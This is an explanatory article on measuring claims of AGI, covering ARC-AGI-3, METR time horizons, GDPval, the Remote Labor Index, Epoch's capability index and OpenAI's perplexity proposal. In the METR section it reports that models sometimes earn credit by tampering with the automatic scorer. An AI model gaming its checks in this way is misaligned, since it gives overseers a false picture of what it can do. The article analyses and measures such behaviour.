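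The 99.9% therefore better describes how well Astra, as a product, learns games of this kind, while the 62.7% is better for ranking it against other companies' models. People should not mix the two, but TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

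With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after models could complete the games, but it now acknowledges that this isn't true of Astra.

However, people were much cheaper than the 99.9% run, even allowing for their failed attempts. The run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. The score doesn't reflect this cost because it counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can do any amount of computation between moves without a penalty.

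### One family of puzzles?

All 135 games are turn-based and played on a small coloured grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. A system could be excellent at discovering the rules of a grid game but poor at learning a colleague's preferences, a new language or the layout of a warehouse.

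ARC Prize tries to make the games different from one another. To check this, it asks whether one program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This prevents near-duplicates, but a set of games could pass the check and still leave out most of what people learn.

Researchers also disagree about which skill limits models on the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If so, models may score low partly because they have trouble seeing objects in a grid of numbers. ARC Prize replies that perception can't be the main obstacle, because a model could solve a game it had failed before once the harness included the right strategy. But the Duke harness also let the model run its own code on the record of the game, which may have helped it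 perceive the objects.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, objects to Chollet's definition itself. It accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is. Chollet's definition undervalues, for example, the deep legal understanding of an experienced judge who learns slowly. Still, a system that knew a great deal but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job would fall short of what most people mean by AGI.

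When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after testing Astra. It considers Astra real progress towards generalisation, but says the games, unlike the complex real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

### Do developers train for it?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all published ARC-AGI scores when describing their models, and ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. This sponsorship creates a possible conflict of interest, although ARC Prize has appointed an academic panel to audit its testing.

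Keeping the games private prevents developers from memorising them, but not from training on thousands of similar ones. The launch paper describes such training as a way to inflate scores, and ARC Prize says its official leaderboard will try to discount gains from targeting the test. ARC Prize can refuse a special harness, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

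Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score divides only by actions taken during the game. It doesn't account for the trillions of words a model learned from or any practice it had on similar games. Two models that need the same number of moves get the same score, even if one has trained on a million grid games and the other on none. The formula would rate the model with no such training far higher. The benchmark controls for prior knowledge only to the extent that its games differ in kind from those a model trained on, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can check that.

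### What repeated saturation shows

Models took five years to score above 75% on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. Progress may have sped up because models are getting better at learning in general, because developers have become faster at preparing for whatever ARC Prize publishes, or for both reasons.

The low scores at the start of each version are also weaker evidence than they look. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen partly because current models fail at them will produce low scores at first, even if those models learn most other new things well. A score near zero also doesn't mean that a high score is far away. The top score was 0.37% in March, but by September scores on the same benchmark had risen too far for that figure to show that AI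 was nowhere near human learning.

The two explanations predict different results on the next unfamiliar test. If Astra has general ability, it should do well on new kinds of tasks from the first day, before any developer has seen their format. To give it a fair chance, testers would have to choose the tasks without first checking which ones current models fail, keep the model's memory switched on, and report the average person's score as well as the best person's.

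## Measuring the work a system can complete

An employer who wants to know whether an AI system can do a job may not care how the system learned. If AGI is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter defines it, the natural test is to give a system tasks that employers pay people to do and see whether it completes them.

### From timed people to a time horizon

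METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

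Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task, and an automatic scorer marked each run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

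P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Exam designers use the same formula for test questions, but with the question's difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon."

Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6.

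| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. For P to be 0.8, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β at 0.6, log₂ h − log₂ t is about 2.31, so t is 10 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.54 and 0.69.

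A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. On this curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about three minutes. But that figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a model with the same chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If its 50% horizon were 10 hours, its 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks.

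The 10 hours in a 10-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed on some 10-hour tasks and always fail on others. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

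### The longest horizons

The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Two months later, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

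The reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them and used estimates for the other 26. When a model solves nearly everything else, a few of these long tasks largely determine its horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the task set "nearly saturated".

Cheating makes the problem worse. A model can sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the automatic scorer. METR looks for such runs and has to decide how to count them. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours), depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can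 change the result as much as a year and a half of progress would.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

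### How much an hour means

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

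Outside that range, the relationship is close to a straight line. The leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the flat stretch matters most for older ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the horizons. But the data include too few tasks of several weeks to check whether the line stays straight at that length.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for such gaps. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, since the times of those who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change a 10-hour horizon to anything from about 4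 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress on these tasks is more certain than any one model's horizon.

The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that on some real tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 10 hours might take a maintainer half an hour to two hours. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, not to that of an experienced employee.

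### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the results. Much office work has neither feature. An employee may have to find out what a client wants, notice that two departments disagree, and decide when a report is good enough.

Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. This is decent evidence that progress doesn't stop wherever work gets messy. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

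Tasks that can be scored automatically are also easier to train on, because developers can't easily reward a model for good advice if it may take a year to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that this may not extend to work that is harder to check. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks could therefore grow faster than the ability to do an ordinary job.

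Data from inside AI companies suggest that models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's method would indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. From models' general capability scores, he estimates that METR's method would give 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

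Some of that gap probably comes from the people used for comparison. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experts take, the contractors' slower pace could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for messiness and other causes. Naam also compares the companies' data with a projection, because METR hasn't published reliable horizons for the newest models. His evidence is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task an office can delegate, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

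### Two tests of finished work

Other researchers judge the work itself instead of converting it into hours. Two benchmarks from October 2025 did this and gave very different pictures.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The researchers published 220 of the tasks. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or rated them equal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

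*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project had a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. Graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

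| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Real freelance projects |
| Typical result | A document, spreadsheet or presentation | A whole project, often with images, video or 3D designs |
| Graders' decision | Which of two pieces of work is better | Whether a client would accept the project |
| Best first score (2025) | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% accepted |

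The scores differ partly because the tasks differ. A language model produces text and spreadsheets much more easily than an animation or a building plan. The freelance projects were also longer. They took people an average of nearly 29 hours, compared with about seven for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results, so scores on tasks that come with all the necessary background may overstate what the models can do.

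Longer projects also give a system more chances to fail. If a client accepts a ten-part project only when every part is good enough, a system that gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will pass 2.8% of the time. If graders judged the parts separately, it would score 70%. So a system could do most of each project well and still score very low on the Remote Labor Index. Such a system could save a freelancer a lot of time without being able to replace them.

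GDPval has the opposite weakness. If graders prefer a model's work in half of the comparisons, the model matches professionals on that measure, but its errors may be more or less serious than theirs. An accountant who writes better-looking reports than a colleague but occasionally invents a figure may be the worse employee. GDPval is better suited to testing whether AI can produce drafts of professional quality, and the Remote Labor Index to testing whether it can take over whole projects.

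These first scores are over a year old and don't describe current systems. A current model's score also depends heavily on which work benchmark is used. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which include 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Epoch AI tested six models more directly in November 2026 by giving them tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. The result comes from one organisation with its own standards, and its research work isn't typical of most jobs. But anyone who claims these models can replace professionals in general has to explain why they fell short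 at Epoch.

### From more output to finished products

An AI system can speed up part of a job without producing more of what customers want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

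Bottlenecks could explain much of the difference. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time spent on a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing and talking to users. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the time it used to, so the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 56%. Some of the extra activity may also have little value, since people can write more code without improving the product.

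Downloads are a harsher test because they also depend on how many programs people want. If every developer released twice as many apps, users wouldn't necessarily install twice as many, so the lack of extra downloads doesn't mean the new programs were bad. It does show why we can't measure economic value by counting lines of code or completed tasks.

Experiments on a single task avoid this problem but leave out the bottlenecks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure how much sooner a research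 team would finish a project.

At Anthropic, the gains may reach a finished product, because its product is AI models. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

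Even a large gain in output per worker would be weak evidence of AGI on its own. Spreadsheets made accountants far more productive, but a spreadsheet can't do an accountant's job. Showing that a system outperforms people requires evidence of what it does without their help, or at least a record of how often someone had to step in.

### When work changes and when it is physical

A benchmark based on economic value can go out of date because AI succeeds at it. Suppose employers spend £60 million a year on desk tasks that AI can do and £40 million on tasks that it can't. AI can do 60% of the work by value. If competition cuts the price of the automated tasks by 90% and employers buy the same amount as before, they will spend £6 million on those tasks and still £40 million on the others. The share of the work that AI can do, measured by value, falls to 13%, although it can do the same tasks as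 before.

In practice, employers would probably buy more of the cheaper work, and people would move into new jobs. Testers can avoid some of the confusion by fixing the weights in advance, using wages from a year before the automation. The result would then show what share of that year's work, weighted by wages, AI can do, but not whether AI can do most of the work that people are still paid for. Anyone who bases an announcement on a share of economic value should therefore name the year.

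GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks also leave out physical work. This is reasonable if the definition of AGI covers only mental abilities, but "most economically valuable work" includes physical work too. If 40% of wages go to physical work, a system that could do 80% of the rest, measured by pay, would do 48% of the total, which is less than half. Robots might later do the physical work, but a high score on desk work doesn't show that the same system could control them.

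### Useful work without general ability

A system might also succeed at a great deal of work without general ability. This objection applies most to METR's horizon, because its tasks come mainly from a few computing fields. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of a few minutes in another field, and its software horizon alone wouldn't reveal this.

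GDPval covers 44 occupations, so it gives better evidence of breadth. It also partly answers the objection that thousands of separate programs could together pass Nilsson's employment test, because it gives all the tasks to one model. But developers can prepare that model for each occupation in advance, using examples and feedback from professionals. Although employers would see this preparation as good product design, in Chollet's view it makes a high score poor evidence of intelligence.

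Testers could measure whether a system can learn new jobs by choosing occupations at random after its release, including some its developers hadn't prepared it for. They could give the system the handbook and training a new employee gets, then measure its work over several weeks. A system that learned most of those jobs would satisfy much of both the economic and the adaptation definitions.

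## Putting models on one general scale

Ability profiles, puzzle scores and time horizons describe different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A single number for general ability would let people compare any two models and follow progress over many years. But the number would be useful only if it helped predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. Researchers have tried to find such a number by combining benchmark scores, by looking for a factor the scores have in common, and by measuring how well a model predicts text.

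### Combining benchmarks

A plain average of benchmark scores would mislead because models are tested on different benchmarks. A model tested only on hard ones would look worse than a weaker model tested only on easy ones. Benchmarks also saturate, so few can distinguish the models of 2023 from one another and also do so for those of 2026.

For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It uses the same kind of curve as item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an exam question:

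score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a again sets the steepness.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 1, and model A scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)), which is about 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. Model B took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A and 3 units above the easier benchmark. The formula predicts that B would score about 95% on the easier one. A computer does the same for all the models and benchmarks at once, searching for the values that best fit the known scores.

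Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives some of the scores listed at the start of September 2026, before Epoch AI added GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
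| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The last three models are less than a point apart, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the index can't rank them. It is better at showing long-run change. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. The top score among other models rose by about 6 points a year.

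The index's 59 benchmarks include FrontierMath, chess puzzles, factual questions, the first two ARC-AGI sets and SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch labels "Flawed". One flawed benchmark among 59 probably does little harm. A gap that all 59 share would matter more, because the index can't reflect an ability that none of them tests. Even the two models with the highest ECI scores fell short when Epoch tried them on its own work.

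### Equal steps and equal gains

It is tempting to conclude that a model that gains 10 points has improved twice as much as one that gains 5. The formula doesn't justify this. Write A for e^C and B for e^D, and it becomes:

score = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

This version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, but it changes the gaps between models. Models with C = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced on the original scale. On the new scale they have A = 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first. We can't use benchmark results to determine which scale is right, because both scales fit every result equally well.

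The models are in the same order on both scales, but whether AI improved as much in 2026 as in 2025 depends on the scale. So the ECI can rise steadily while METR's time horizons grow exponentially over the same years.

Equal steps can also have very different practical effects. With a = 1, a model that moves from 5 units below a task's difficulty to 4 units below it raises its success rate from 0.7% to 1.8%, which an employer would not notice. Moving from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it raises the rate from 38% to 62%. If the employer needs 99%, the model must still improve by about four more units.

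### Looking for a common factor

A single index makes most sense if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) tested this on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. He treated the models as a psychologist would treat people taking a set of mental tests. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so most of his calculations use fewer models and benchmarks.

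His method, principal component analysis, first puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and calculates what share of the total variation this sum accounts for. With five benchmarks and plenty of models, the share would be about 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they all ranked and spaced the models identically.

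Scores on eight benchmarks were positively correlated in all 28 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first factor explained 90% of the variation in those scores. In people, it typically explains 40–60% of the variation in mental test scores. Krakauer also cites an earlier study of 591 models that found a figure of about 66%.

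Much of the 90% comes from mixing old and new models, so it is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks. Among children aged 5 to 15, spelling ability correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The first factor then explained 77% of what remained. Some of that may still reflect size and cost, since developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the small ones tend to do worse on everything.

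He also split the models by period, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor splintered when reasoning models arrived, because they gained more on hard mathematics and science than on recalling facts. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as he acknowledges. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if nothing connected the benchmarks. With three models, it would explain at least half. Saturation may also have weakened the correlations in the last period, since small differences near the top of a benchmark are largely noise.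 And when Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, keeping the old ones, the first factor's share of the variation never fell below 90%.

After he removes the first factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five main benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, even if the models have no specialities. The more informative result is that competition mathematics still goes with graduate-level science,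 and school mathematics with programming.

Krakauer's results make it reasonable to summarise scores on these benchmarks with one number. They don't show that any model is generally intelligent, because a common factor describes differences between the models in a group. If twenty programs did badly on every test, scoring between 1% and 10%, their scores could still have a very strong common factor as long as the same programs always did best.

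### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of each task on a set of fixed scales and use a model's results at each level of demand to predict whether the model will succeed on new tasks.

Suppose tasks are rated from 0 to 5 on how much knowledge they need and, separately, how much reasoning. A model succeeds half the time on tasks that need level 4 knowledge but little reasoning, and half the time on tasks that need level 2 reasoning but little knowledge. It will probably succeed on a new task that needs level 3 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, and probably fail on one that needs level 1 knowledge and level 3 reasoning. An index that gives each model one score and each task one difficulty might rate these two tasks as equally hard and predict the same result for both.

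Unlike a common factor, these predictions can clearly fail, because testers can hold back some tasks, predict the model's results on them, and count how many predictions were right. Any accuracy figure should be compared with that of a simple guess. If a model succeeds on 85% of the tasks, someone who predicts success every time will be right 85% of the time without rating anything.

The ratings also have to capture what makes a task hard for a model. A rater would say that comparing 2.11 with 2.9 takes very little reasoning, yet models that are good at mathematics have got it wrong. A scale built on human ideas of difficulty will miss such failures unless its predictions are tested on tasks that look easy.

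### Measuring how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text they haven't seen, a measure developers already track during training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reasons that a model's abilities come from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and that later training and prompting mostly draw those abilities out.

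Log-perplexity is the model's average error per token:

L = −(1/t) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ)

Here t is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, then L = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 ≈ 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.15. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

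Perplexity is e^L if L is calculated with natural logarithms, as in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, and 2^L if it is calculated with logarithms to base 2, which measure the error in bits. Pachocki equates his measure with cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally calculates with natural logarithms, so the third column is probably the right one.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (natural logarithms) | Perplexity (base 2) |
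|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Below 1.74 |

These small differences add up over a long text. With natural logarithms, a model at 0.80 gives a typical 100-token passage about 180 million times the probability that a model at 0.99 gives it (e^(0.19 × 100)).

According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models scoring below 0.8 had major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He argues that the measure will stay informative as benchmarks come and go. He also wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he hasn't proposed a first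 limit or a date.

### What prediction error leaves out

A model can improve a lot without getting much better at predicting text. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4. Mowshowitz infers that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

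In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much the measure misses. For 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the log-perplexity of the base model, meaning the model before its later training. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that figure and the model's release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace came from something other than better prediction (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

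If the same holds for commercial models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other improvements. The release date in his formula also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including any extra training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, so some of the 6.9 points may come from better preparation for tests rather than greater ability.

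Pachocki accepts the basic objection. In his list of the measure's limits, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces, he says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He defends the measure by arguing that progress in prediction is the main source of new and surprising abilities. That may be a reason to watch perplexity for early signs of new abilities, but not to rank finished models by it.

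### Whose text, and whose tokens

A log-perplexity score also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed, held-out sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Another company's model might do worse on this code because it hasn't learned OpenAI's naming habits. Other companies can't publish comparable figures unless OpenAI shares the sample, but if it does, the code could leak into training data.

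Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that the amount of held-out data is small. In another post, to which Ivanov replies, Ord worries that a test on code could exaggerate recent models' general improvement, because they train more on code than older models did. Ivanov found that using web pages or a mixture of other texts instead of code barely changed his result. This is reassuring about the method, but he tested open models, so it doesn't settle whether the measurement distorted OpenAI's curve.

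A model's log-perplexity also depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same probability, with a total error of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.2. Ivanov adjusted for this. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have done so in its graph, even though GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4.

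Microsoft's AI chief similarly objected that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Using agreed texts and scoring per character would resolve much of this problem if companies want to cooperate. But if a low score triggered a limit, they would have a reason to keep their scores high. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

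Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. They are right, because the measure rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. If most people on a forum give the same wrong answer, the model that best predicts the forum will predict that answer too.

### Which abilities come next

The measure also didn't let anyone predict what models would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki agrees that it was "not at all clear a priori". He expects more abilities to appear as models reach values between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

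Nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, which is part of the difficulty. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.8 removed about half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the rest. If the floor is 0.3, the first step removed only about 28% of the avoidable error, and the second would remove 20% of the rest. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, but he can't say how much larger without knowing where it is.

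### Where people would fall on the scale

Someone would have to decide which value counts as human level before using any of these numbers to judge a claim of AGI. OpenAI gives no human comparison for its perplexity figures, and employers don't pay programmers to predict the next few characters of a colleague's code.

People could take the benchmarks in Epoch's index, but its formula assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty for everyone. Li and colleagues' results on exam questions make that unlikely.

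Suppose a test of everyday questions has a difficulty of 0 for models, a graduate physics test has a difficulty of 3, and both have a = 1. An ordinary adult gets 98% on the everyday questions and 5% on the physics test. Her capability is about 3.9 based on the first result but about 0.1 based on the second. A model with a capability of 2 would therefore be well below human level or well above it, depending on which result we used.

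## Worked example: judging the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

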